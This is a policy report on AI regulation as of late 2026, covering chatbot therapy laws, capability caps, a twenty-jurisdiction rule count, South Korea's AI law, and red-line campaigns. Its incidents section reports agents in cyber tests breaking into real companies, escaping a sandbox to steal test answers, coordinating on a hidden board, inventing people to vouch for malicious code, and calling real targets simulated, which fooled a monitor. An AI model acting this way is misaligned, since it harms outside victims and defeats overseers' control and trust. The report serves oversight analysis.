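The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate suspected violations and impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Some companies made early changes on their own. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that Ash, a therapy app, was turning away users in Illinois. Another app, Earkick, had stopped calling its chatbot a counsellor and now described it as a chatbot for self care.

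Earkick's new description shows the law's main weakness, which is that a company may be able to avoid the law by not calling its product therapy. Suppose two companies build products on the same model, and one sells an "AI therapist" while the other sells a general assistant. A user tells each product about panic attacks, and both suggest the same breathing exercise and ask the same questions about frightening thoughts. The first company has broken the law, but the second can argue that it never offered therapy, even though its user received much the same thing.

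Under the usual distinction, this law is a use prohibition, and whether it applies to companies that sell directly to the public depends largely on how they describe the product. It still makes people less likely to mistake a chatbot for professional care, and it stops clinics from quietly handing clients over to one. But it may also push people from specialised apps, some of which have clinical safeguards, towards general chatbots that have fewer. Utah took a milder approach in 2025, requiring mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limiting how they use personal information.

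### Measuring agency and capping it by field

Boddy and Joseph propose that regulators measure how much agency a system has and set a maximum for each field. This limit would not depend on a product's label or on a list of permitted actions. A hospital could use a very capable model, for example, if the developer kept the model's agency low.

Probes would measure the three parts of agency (rigid preferences, independence and persistence). A probe is a simple formula trained to estimate a property from the numbers inside a model as it runs. For example, one probe would measure independence, and another would supply a direction, *v*, in which to push the model's numbers to change it. The push would change the internal state *h* to *h* + *αv*, where *α* is the strength of the push. Software would adjust *α* until the measurement reached its target on a scale from −1 to 1.

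As a hypothetical example, a regulator might cap independence at −0.5 for an agent that renews prescriptions and at 0.3 for one that books appointments. If the prescribing agent's reading was 0.1, the software would keep adjusting the agent until the reading fell to −0.5. The agent should then ask a physician more often instead of guessing.

Internal numbers would be harder for a model to fake than answers, and insurers could use the readings to set premiums. But Boddy and Joseph report no experiment and rely on earlier work by Yida Chen and colleagues, who used probes to read and change a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and economic status. A tendency to keep pursuing a goal over hundreds of steps is probably much harder to isolate than a guess about somebody's age.

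Even a working probe would leave two problems. First, its readings might be hard to compare across models. The proposed unit is a typical variation in the probe's reading on a set of test cases, and the same shift might change one model's behaviour far more than another's. Second, some of an agent's persistence comes from outside the model. A deployer could write a short program that restarts the agent whenever it gives up, and the probe's reading might not change at all.

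A cap on agency would also fail to prevent many medical errors, because an agent that always asks permission and gives up easily can still recommend the wrong drug. Utah's list of drugs is cruder, but a pharmacist can check a prescription against it in seconds.

### Why these limits don't carry over to general agents

Utah had several advantages unrelated to AI. Its law already forbade unlicensed prescribing, so officials only had to write exceptions. It also already had a licensing division, with physicians to consult. And because physicians make the same decisions every day, the state can compare the AI's choices with theirs.

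Doctronic's AI also has a short list of possible actions. It can renew 190 drugs for one of three permitted lengths of time and must not change the dose, so it can issue only 570 kinds of renewal. A general agent that takes ten steps with 20 tools has 20^10 possible sequences, or about 10 trillion, not counting the different inputs it could give each tool. No regulator could approve those one by one. The EU's human oversight duty avoids this problem by requiring that people be able to stop a high-risk agent, without listing what the agent may do.

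Illinois had a licensed profession and a regulator as well, but therapy consists of conversation, and no pharmacist checks what the chatbot tells the user. A general agent raises both difficulties. If a user asks it to "sort out my skin", it might give advice, order a non-prescription cream and fill in a form for an online clinic. Only the form leads to a licensed prescriber who can refuse. The same agent might then move money and apply for a job on the user's behalf, and no single agency supervises all of these activities.

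A state can still control the points where an agent needs someone else's approval, such as a pharmacy counter or a bank's confirmation screen. To limit the agent's other actions to a closed list, the state would have to decide in advance what people may ask a general-purpose assistant to do, which would remove most of the reason for having one.

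## A count of the rules in twenty jurisdictions

The United States and China can regulate the most capable AI models where companies build them. Other governments mostly have to regulate models that foreign companies have already trained. In an August 2026 working paper, Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty of these other jurisdictions and counted how many of the rules are binding and how many limit what a system can do.

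### How the researchers counted

The sample consists of the European Union, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Canada, Brazil, Chile, Peru, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, India, Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia. The research team chose them partly for regional spread and partly for the languages it could read, so the results may not hold for other countries. By outside estimates, no company based in any of the twenty had used more than 10^26 operations to train a model by 30 July 2026.

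The team read laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills. A document qualified if it defined general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or addressed a risk specific to it. Court judgments, companies' voluntary commitments and rules on defence did not qualify. From the 101 qualifying documents, the team extracted every provision on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting misconduct, or reporting serious incidents. Each record was usually one section of a document.

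Anthropic's Claude helped extract about four-fifths of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction. The result was 382 provisions and 205 records of completed searches that found nothing.

### Few binding duties for developers

Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of them, Brazil 18, the United Kingdom 12 and South Korea 8. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own, although EU law applies in two of these, France and Germany.

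Many of the binding provisions don't apply to the companies that build models. All twelve British ones come from the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none imposes a duty on providers of general-purpose models. Brazil's binding rules come from criminal law, election law and the administration of its courts.

The gap is clearest for evaluation. Of 136 provisions on evaluating AI, six are in binding law, and two of those apply to a model's developer: Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI law. But Schwab and colleagues claim in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty on developers, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

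Most of the 136 provisions let organisations evaluate their own systems, and most specify a kind of test but not what result would count as a failure. Eleven jurisdictions have an AI safety institute or a similar body, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, cannot order a company to fix a dangerous ability it discovers in a model.

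### Uses and abilities

The count includes 127 prohibitions. Ninety forbid a use, 24 forbid a capability, and 13 forbid a harmful outcome regardless of the system's design or its user's intent. About half of the use prohibitions are in binding law, but only about a fifth of the capability prohibitions are (around five provisions). Ten of the 24 capability prohibitions come from the United Arab Emirates, six from Australia and three from India.

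Bans on particular uses of AI are more common partly because legislators can build on existing law. A country that already punishes people for sharing intimate images without consent can extend the offence to AI-generated images with a short amendment. Few countries have an existing law on self-copying software that they could extend to AI systems in the same way.

Even when governments worry about the same danger, their rules have little in common. Schwab and colleagues found four quite different approaches to the risk of losing control of an AI system.

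| Source | What it asks for | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics guidance in the United Arab Emirates | AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people | Nobody |
| New South Wales AI Assessment Framework | Limits on self-replication, and a switch that stops the system in real time | The state's own agencies |
| India's AI Governance Guidelines | A person approves critical actions before the system takes them | Nobody |
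| The EU's Code of Practice | The developer does not proceed if the risk is unacceptable | Companies that sign it |

The Emirati wording is the broadest, but the New South Wales framework would affect an agent's design more. Under that framework, agencies assess whether a system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception or self-preservation. A company selling the same agent to private customers in Sydney does not have to make those assessments. India's guideline calls for a person to approve an agent's most serious actions but does not limit the agent's abilities.

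### Testing before release

Schwab and colleagues argue that the difference between use and capability matters because a model's capabilities can be tested before its release, whereas an authority can enforce a ban on a use only after someone has misused the model.

Suppose a new model can break into hospital networks. A tester can discover this before any customer has access by running the model against a copy of such a network, but no test can show which of a million future customers will attack a real hospital. If the law forbids only the attack, the police have nothing to investigate until it happens.

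That is a good argument where the harm would be irreversible, but the existing rules seldom provide for the testing it depends on. None of the 127 prohibitions takes effect at a set capability threshold. Only two evaluation provisions in the sample call for measuring how much a model adds to what a person could already do, and only four call for testing whether people can stop or override a system.

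A capability ban would also keep the model from the hospital's own security staff, much as the June order against Anthropic cut off defenders. A use prohibition can have some effect before release. For example, the EU's ban on intimate images makes providers build in safeguards.

Anton Leicht, a policy writer whose work the study discusses, argues that countries without a leading developer should concentrate on how people deploy AI, and by this count they mostly do. Peru, for example, can prosecute someone who misuses a model in Lima far more easily than it can inspect a training run in California.

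### What the numbers leave out

The count gives every provision the same weight, so one line of Emirati ethics guidance counts as much as an EU ban that carries a fine of 35 million euros. The ratio of nearly four to one therefore describes what officials have written and is weak evidence of how much any company has had to change.

The 22 percent figure also measures whether rules are legally binding, not how much pressure they put on companies. Companies may treat some non-binding rules much as they would a law. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence.

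Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that the EU's strong showing comes partly from their method, because they built their categories partly from the EU AI Act. They also tested the effect of removing twelve documents that qualified only because they defined generative AI, and the overall pattern remained.

The count could change quickly. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would require developers to assess risks and evaluate models, but none had passed by the end of July 2026.

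### South Korea's AI Basic Act

Apart from the EU, South Korea is the only jurisdiction in the sample with its own binding duties for providers of general-purpose AI. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the law has three parts: transparency about generative and high-impact AI, safety duties for the most advanced models, and wider duties for "high-impact" systems in sensitive fields.

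Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that a company responsible for a high-impact system must have a plan to protect users, a way for people to intervene, and records of its safety measures. The company must also try to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before building it into a product. Under the draft decree described in Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, the assessment identifies who may be affected, which of their rights are at stake, and the likely social and economic consequences.

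Suppose a lender in Seoul uses an agent to approve or refuse loans, and the agent counts as high-impact. A person must be able to intervene, which may require changing the product. The other requirements on the list are planning and paperwork, and the agent can keep all its tools and abilities.

South Korea's safety duties for "high-performance" AI begin at 10^26 operations of training. According to Cooley, they include a risk management plan and measures to protect users throughout the system's life. A model must also be state of the art and meet a test of how severe its risks are. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be above the EU's threshold but outside South Korea's category. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a system can be both high-performance and high-impact, in which case both sets of duties apply.

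No South Korean company had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations by the end of July, according to the estimates used to choose the twenty jurisdictions. The safety duties could therefore have applied only to foreign models at that point.

The penalties would be small for a company able to pay for 10^26 operations. Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation* reports that officials will issue corrective orders first and that fines for persistent violations cannot exceed 30 million won, roughly 20,000 US dollars.

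Even those fines are mostly on hold. In December 2025 the science ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised to suspend fines for a time (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). The grace period lasts at least a year, and officials may extend it (Asia News Network, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). The US International Trade Administration reports an exception for serious social harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations. For most of 2026, then, a company that neglected its duties was more likely to be contacted by the government's help desk than investigated.

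*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), published by the think tank ITIF before the law took effect, criticises the law's compute threshold as blunt and complains of "process-heavy reporting rather than performance-based oversight". The second criticism is fair, since none of the law's main duties is a performance standard. The law also lacks a channel for reporting serious incidents. Under voluntary guidelines, financial companies should report some of them, and a draft notice for high-performance AI, which was out for consultation when the mapping study appeared, may partly fill the gap.

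### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Schwab and colleagues left it out of their count because it addresses AI in general, although eight of their jurisdictions had negotiated or signed it.

The Council of Europe's explanatory report says that Article 16 of the treaty requires each government to assess the need for a ban or moratorium on uses of AI that it considers "incompatible" with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each government also decides whether a ban is the right response. It should consider one only if the risk is unacceptable, and should review the ban later in case it is no longer needed.

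A government that makes this assessment honestly and bans nothing has done what the article requires. The article places a process obligation on states, and it concerns uses of AI rather than abilities. The explanatory report comes closer to addressing an agent's design when, in a passage on human oversight, it recommends "built-in operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" where appropriate. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe found that the draft treaty often contained "very general and abstract provisions", because the treaty had to suit countries with different legal and political traditions.

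### The call for red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), a campaign launched that September, urged governments to go much further by agreeing on "do-not-cross" limits for AI by the end of 2026. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations support it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese developer Z.ai have both signed.

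The Global Call for AI Red Lines defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances", and proposes that states agree on them internationally. A red line can therefore be a use prohibition, such as a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, or a capability limit, such as a ban on developing systems that people cannot shut down after losing control of them. The EU's ban on live facial recognition by police is a use prohibition but not a red line by this definition, because it has exceptions.

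The campaign offers these as examples and does not endorse any specific red line. Some of the examples are less strict than its definition. The example on cyberattacks forbids the "uncontrolled release" of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, which seems to permit a controlled release. The example on weapons of mass destruction forbids deploying a system that helps to develop them, but not building such a system.

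Red lines can also shift the burden of proof to developers. Under an ordinary use prohibition, an authority usually has to show that somebody broke the rule. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a group of leading scientists, would instead require developers to show through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross a line, which is a very demanding standard for a general agent.

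According to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the same six concerns emerged at each of its workshops:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- lethal autonomous weapons;
- mass manipulation;
- children's safety.

Schwab and colleagues found that 43 percent of their 127 prohibitions fell within this list of six concerns. Only one prohibition covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covered offensive cyber capabilities. They could not assess autonomous weapons because they excluded military rules. Eight of the EU's binding bans, including the one on scraping faces from the internet, match none of the six concerns.

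The result depends partly on which list is used. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes a meeting that settled on seven areas, including human rights. Of the prohibitions, 54 percent fall within those areas. But the gaps on weapons and cyberattacks are the same with either list. Caio Machado, who co-wrote the study, is from The Future Society, so the study is not entirely independent of the campaign. However, its finding that negotiators would have little national law to copy does not make the campaign's task look easier.

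Enforcement would be even harder. The campaign suggests a treaty, national licensing of advanced systems, and an international body to verify compliance, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. In the twenty jurisdictions, more than half of the prohibitions don't specify who would detect a breach, and only about eight assign monitoring to someone other than the party they regulate.

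The campaign's deadline is weeks away. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, where Secretary-General António Guterres called for worldwide controls, as Johnson reports in *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The campaign reports workshops and contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries, but no agreement.

Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can close some of the gaps without waiting for a treaty, by attaching legal consequences to existing evaluations. For example, the United Kingdom could let its AI Security Institute order a company to fix a dangerous model. The government would also have to make testing compulsory, because the institute currently tests only models that companies choose to submit, and companies might stop submitting them if they expected such orders.

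## What the law did when agents exceeded their bounds

During tests in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the computers of companies that had no part in the tests. California's incident law and the EU's duties for general-purpose models were already in force, so these events show how much such rules do in practice. Amazon sued over a shopping agent that did what its users asked, which raises a different problem.

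### The break-ins

Developers often measure a model's hacking ability with a capture-the-flag exercise. The tester builds a network for a fictional company, hides secret information in it and tells the agent to find it. The developer usually switches off the filters that stop customers from using the model for attacks, because the aim is to learn what the model can do without them. This is reasonable as long as the agent cannot reach computers outside the exercise.

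In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes four cases in which its agents could reach the internet during exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing firm. The instructions told each model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | What it did when its target looked real |
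|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on, in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security firm's database | Kept describing its surroundings as a simulation |
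| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's systems | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

Anthropic has changed its mind about the cause. In July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the first three cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models' written reasoning mostly treated the targets as part of the exercise. Anthropic then re-ran Mythos 5 from different points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. When the surroundings looked more real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now considers the behaviour misaligned, because Mythos 5 read the evidence in ways that justified continuing and pursued its task recklessly. Even the research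 model may have stopped by luck, because it continued the attack in most of its re-runs.

The cause matters for any rule that might follow, because a tester can close an open connection, but that wouldn't make a reckless model safer to use elsewhere. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the exercise, and it thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But in a simulated repeat of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent.

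Meta and Google have said much less. On 5 August, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had exploited a weakness in another company's systems. It blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026), and told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective. Kerns (2026) writes in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular, and reportedly retrieved no information. Google confirmed this only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it. Neither company has said publicly whose systems its models entered, and it is unclear when Google found out.

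In OpenAI's case, by contrast, nobody had left an internet connection open. Its agents found an unknown flaw in OpenAI's own software, used it to reach the internet, and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents discovered a hidden message board where agents left each other notes, and 700 joined the attack.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

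The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in July, although it had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents needed it to download tools, and that staff had not expected them to use it against real people. AISI ran one exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's limits.

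In the worst incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for the code. A volunteer maintainer rejected it. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. They have found no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none. Most of the actions came from one agent's long campaign, so these rates are a poor guide to what would happen in another test.

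AISI concluded that the agents were simply trying to finish their task. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone or forbidden it. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. This is only a partial explanation, because agents also misbehaved when they had everything they needed. AISI admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

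### Who had to report, and who did

California's SB 53 is the first law to check, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google are all based there. A state emergency official told lawmakers at a hearing on 10 August that the law had not required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. Mission Local reports that the law did not cover the Anthropic and Meta cases either.

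Anthropic's disclosure was therefore voluntary. The company began its search on 23 July, found three cases the next day, notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. In that account, Anthropic says it also told the software registry, but does not mention telling a regulator. The EU's AI Office later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, and it is not publicly known whether any developer filed an incident report with it. AISI briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on the day it found the problem, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

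The hacked companies may have had legal duties too, because data breach laws in Europe and every American state can require an organisation to report the loss of personal data. But the two companies that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions, so they could hardly have reported them.

A duty to report near misses might have helped more. Schwab and colleagues cite Gomez and colleagues, who found that neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act has such a duty, or any way to count related incidents together when each is too small to report alone. The break-ins at Anthropic, Meta and Google all resulted from an error in exercises from the same testing firm. If Google knew about its case in May, a report to a shared authority could have warned the testing firm's other customers. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, well before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

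But a reporting rule would have needed a monitoring rule alongside it, because a company cannot report an event it has missed. Anthropic's earliest case happened in January, and the company's July search missed it because the search did not include the right records. Anthropic found the case only in August, while assembling files for the outside evaluator METR.

### What authorities did afterwards

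State attorneys general acted first, using consumer protection law rather than AI law. On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general announced a letter from 15 states demanding an explanation from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)). The states also demanded that OpenAI temporarily stop the kind of testing that had led to the hack, though a letter of this sort is not an order.

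Alabama went further by issuing a subpoena on 24 August. Its attorney general is investigating whether OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products" broke the state's consumer protection laws, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California's attorney general is also investigating. Consumer law fits the case poorly because the victim was another technology company and the agents were running in an internal test. But it lets a state demand documents, which SB 53 did not do in this case.

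Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) wrote in a letter about Meta's case that such misconfigurations are "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". The office asked for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure, none of which exist yet.

The rules in force left containment to the developers. The EU's Code of Practice came closest to requiring it, because signatories promise to manage serious risks throughout development, but they choose how. The duty to make high-risk systems stoppable did not apply, because a hacking test is not a high-risk use. Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the OpenAI incident. The bill's requirements for audits and a shutdown switch do seem to cover it, but its ban on dangerous models would not have stopped the test, because the ban exempted training and evaluation.

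A strict capability limit that banned building models able to break into a company's network would have prevented the break-ins if developers had obeyed it. But developers run these exercises partly to learn whether a model has that ability, so the limit would itself depend on well-contained tests.

### Hacking law without a hacker

Prosecutors would have had strong grounds to charge a person who did what these agents did. In KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute says the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking law.

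The CFAA mainly targets people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and an agent cannot be a defendant. Anthropic had told its models to attack a fictional company, so it is hard to argue that anyone there intended to enter a real one. Britain's Computer Misuse Act presents a similar difficulty because it requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorised. OpenAI said it had been in contact with law enforcement, but no criminal charge over any of the incidents has become public.

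A civil negligence claim does not require intent. A hacked company would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that the harm was foreseeable. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that the law does not hold people responsible for every failure of a machine or a human agent. A person's responsibility depends on what they could foresee and what precautions they took.

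On that test, a claim over a break-in that happened today would be much stronger than one over the January incident. Before July, a developer could say with some justification that it did not expect a model to take a password exercise onto the open internet, but it can't say so now. A claimant's lawyer could also make good use of Anthropic's published list of steps that might have prevented its incidents, which include checking every route to the internet before a test and watching the logs as it runs.

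The amount of money at stake may be small. American courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss, and some of the intrusions did little lasting harm. How Irregular's contracts divide the cost between it and the developers is not public. Anthropic says it is helping the affected organisations with repairs, but it does not mention compensation in its accounts of the intrusions.

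### Amazon and the shopping agent

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with a built-in agent that can find and buy products on Amazon when a customer asks. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent off its site, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival that undermined its advertising.

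On 9 March 2026, a federal judge sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected. She relied on an earlier case in which a company had kept visiting Facebook with users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended her order while it considered the case.

The Ninth Circuit then cancelled the order on 4 August. According to the court staff's summary of the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), Perplexity probably did not "access" Amazon's computers; the customer did, with the Assistant's help. The opinion describes how the Assistant takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. In a passage reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*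 (2026), the judges said the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". The California claim failed for the same reason.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, and on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). General law's limit on where an agent could go therefore lasted a few weeks at most, and for now it is not in force. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the decision may give agent developers some protection from hacking claims.

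Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, goes too far in saying that no statute now lets retailers bar this traffic. The ruling concerns a preliminary order, rests on the facts then before the judges and binds courts only in the western states. Websites can also still try to keep agents out by technical means. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that by 21 September Amazon had blocked Meta's Muse agent from its store and returned to court against Perplexity, which it accused of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Since the ruling depends on how the Assistant works, a different account of the facts could change the result.

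The court's reasoning is convincing when a customer says, "Order the coffee I bought last month." She has an Amazon account, she chose the shop, and the agent clicks the buttons for her. It is less convincing if she says, "Get me the cheapest coffee you can," and the agent logs in to a trade supplier's site with a password it found in her employer's files. Reed and colleagues distinguish the user's choice of a goal from the agent's choice of the means. The more an agent chooses, the stranger it is to say that its user accessed the site.

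The test break-ins are an extreme version of the second case. If the person who sets the task "accesses" the computer, then Anthropic or Irregular accessed the hacked companies' systems, though neither meant to. Otherwise, perhaps nobody accessed them in the sense the statute requires. The Ninth Circuit did not have to decide this question.

### Limits from data protection law

The Assistant's screenshots may show a customer's address and past orders. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would cover this personal data, whatever technology the company uses. Some of its rules can be read as requiring technical limits on an agent.

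A company may use personal data only for a stated purpose, and only as much as it needs for that purpose. Article 25 of the GDPR requires the company to design its systems so that, by default, they process no more than this. Suppose a firm uses an agent to collect invoices from its staff's email. Even if the firm tells the agent to read only the invoices, the agent can still read a message about somebody's illness. Since a model may not follow its instructions, on this argument the firm should forward the invoices to a separate folder and give the agent access only to that folder.

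The break-ins support the factual part of this argument, with some qualification. Telling the models that they had no internet access did not keep them off the internet. But when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Instructions can therefore reduce a risk, but a company that relies on them alone depends on the model following them.

Article 25 of the GDPR does not require a technical block in every case. It also accepts organisational measures, and lets a company take account of cost, risk and the state of the art. The GDPR does not apply when an agent damages something other than personal data, such as a firm's source code, or when people use data for purely personal purposes. Someone who uses an agent on her own inbox is therefore mostly exempt, although the company that provides the agent may still be covered.

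Reed and colleagues raise the broader problem that regulation of this kind assumes the company using a system knows its risks and can control them. With an agent, the model's developer or a firm that adapted the model has much of that knowledge, and some risks appear only when their products interact. Reed and colleagues would keep the company using the system primarily responsible but give suppliers duties too. That seems fair, but it does not weaken the case for technical limits, because the firm with the invoices can decide which folder its agent can open even though it cannot predict what the agent will do.

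Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This would usually cover an agent that rejects job applicants or refuses loans on its own, but not one that buys coffee. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it, or where the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand that a human step in and can contest the result.

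This rule prohibits a use, with exceptions. The agent can keep all its abilities as long as a person makes the decision. A company might try to comply by having an employee approve whatever the agent recommends. The EU's highest court made that harder in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

### What actually stopped the agents

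Most of the limits that worked in 2026 were technical or human, and none of them came from an AI statute.

| Agent | What stopped or limited it | Where the limit came from |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, with its malicious package | The software registry removed the package after about an hour | The registry's own security |
| Anthropic's research model | It stopped when it concluded that its target was real | Probably its training, with some luck |
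| The agents in AISI's test | A volunteer refused the code, and staff ended the runs | Ordinary review and security monitoring |
| OpenAI's agents | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down | The victim's own security |
| Perplexity's Assistant | The customer's login and instructions | The user's permission, after general law failed to add a limit |
| Muse on Amazon | Amazon blocked it | The website's own controls |
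| An agent deciding on loans in the EU | The applicant's rights under Article 22 | General law |

Developers' own safeguards might have stopped more. Anthropic checked its safeguards against the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that the filters on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked all three, and the automatic permission checks in its coding agent would have blocked two. A separate monitor that reads models' reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning described everything as simulated, which led the monitor to treat it that way too.

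These settings protect outsiders only while switched on, and Anthropic and AISI had turned the filters off for their tests, as they were entitled to do. Anthropic has since voluntarily set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run an unreleased model without the filters, and AISI is building tighter network controls and live monitoring, also voluntarily.

Customers usually know little about the settings on the agents they use. The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer, Casper, Kolt and colleagues, examined 30 widely used agents. The developers of 25 had disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it. A few agents that could run unattended had no documented way for a user to stop them. The researchers relied on public documents and developers'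 replies, so some agents may have had undisclosed safety tests or ways to stop them.

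## Bills that would cap capability or its growth

In late 2026, members of Congress and California legislators proposed bills that would limit how capable AI systems may become, or how quickly. None has become law. The federal bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Some of the bills would ban certain AI systems. Others aim to slow how quickly AI systems become more capable, which is called pacing. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a specified level of capability, in one country or worldwide. The main worry behind pacing is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors and might improve faster than people can check them.

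### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

H.R. 10538 (S. 5493 in the Senate) would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After the pause, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system (Cappelletti 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and released it on 23 September.

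Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second is a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The new department would supervise the destruction of any such system and the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, from less capable systems.

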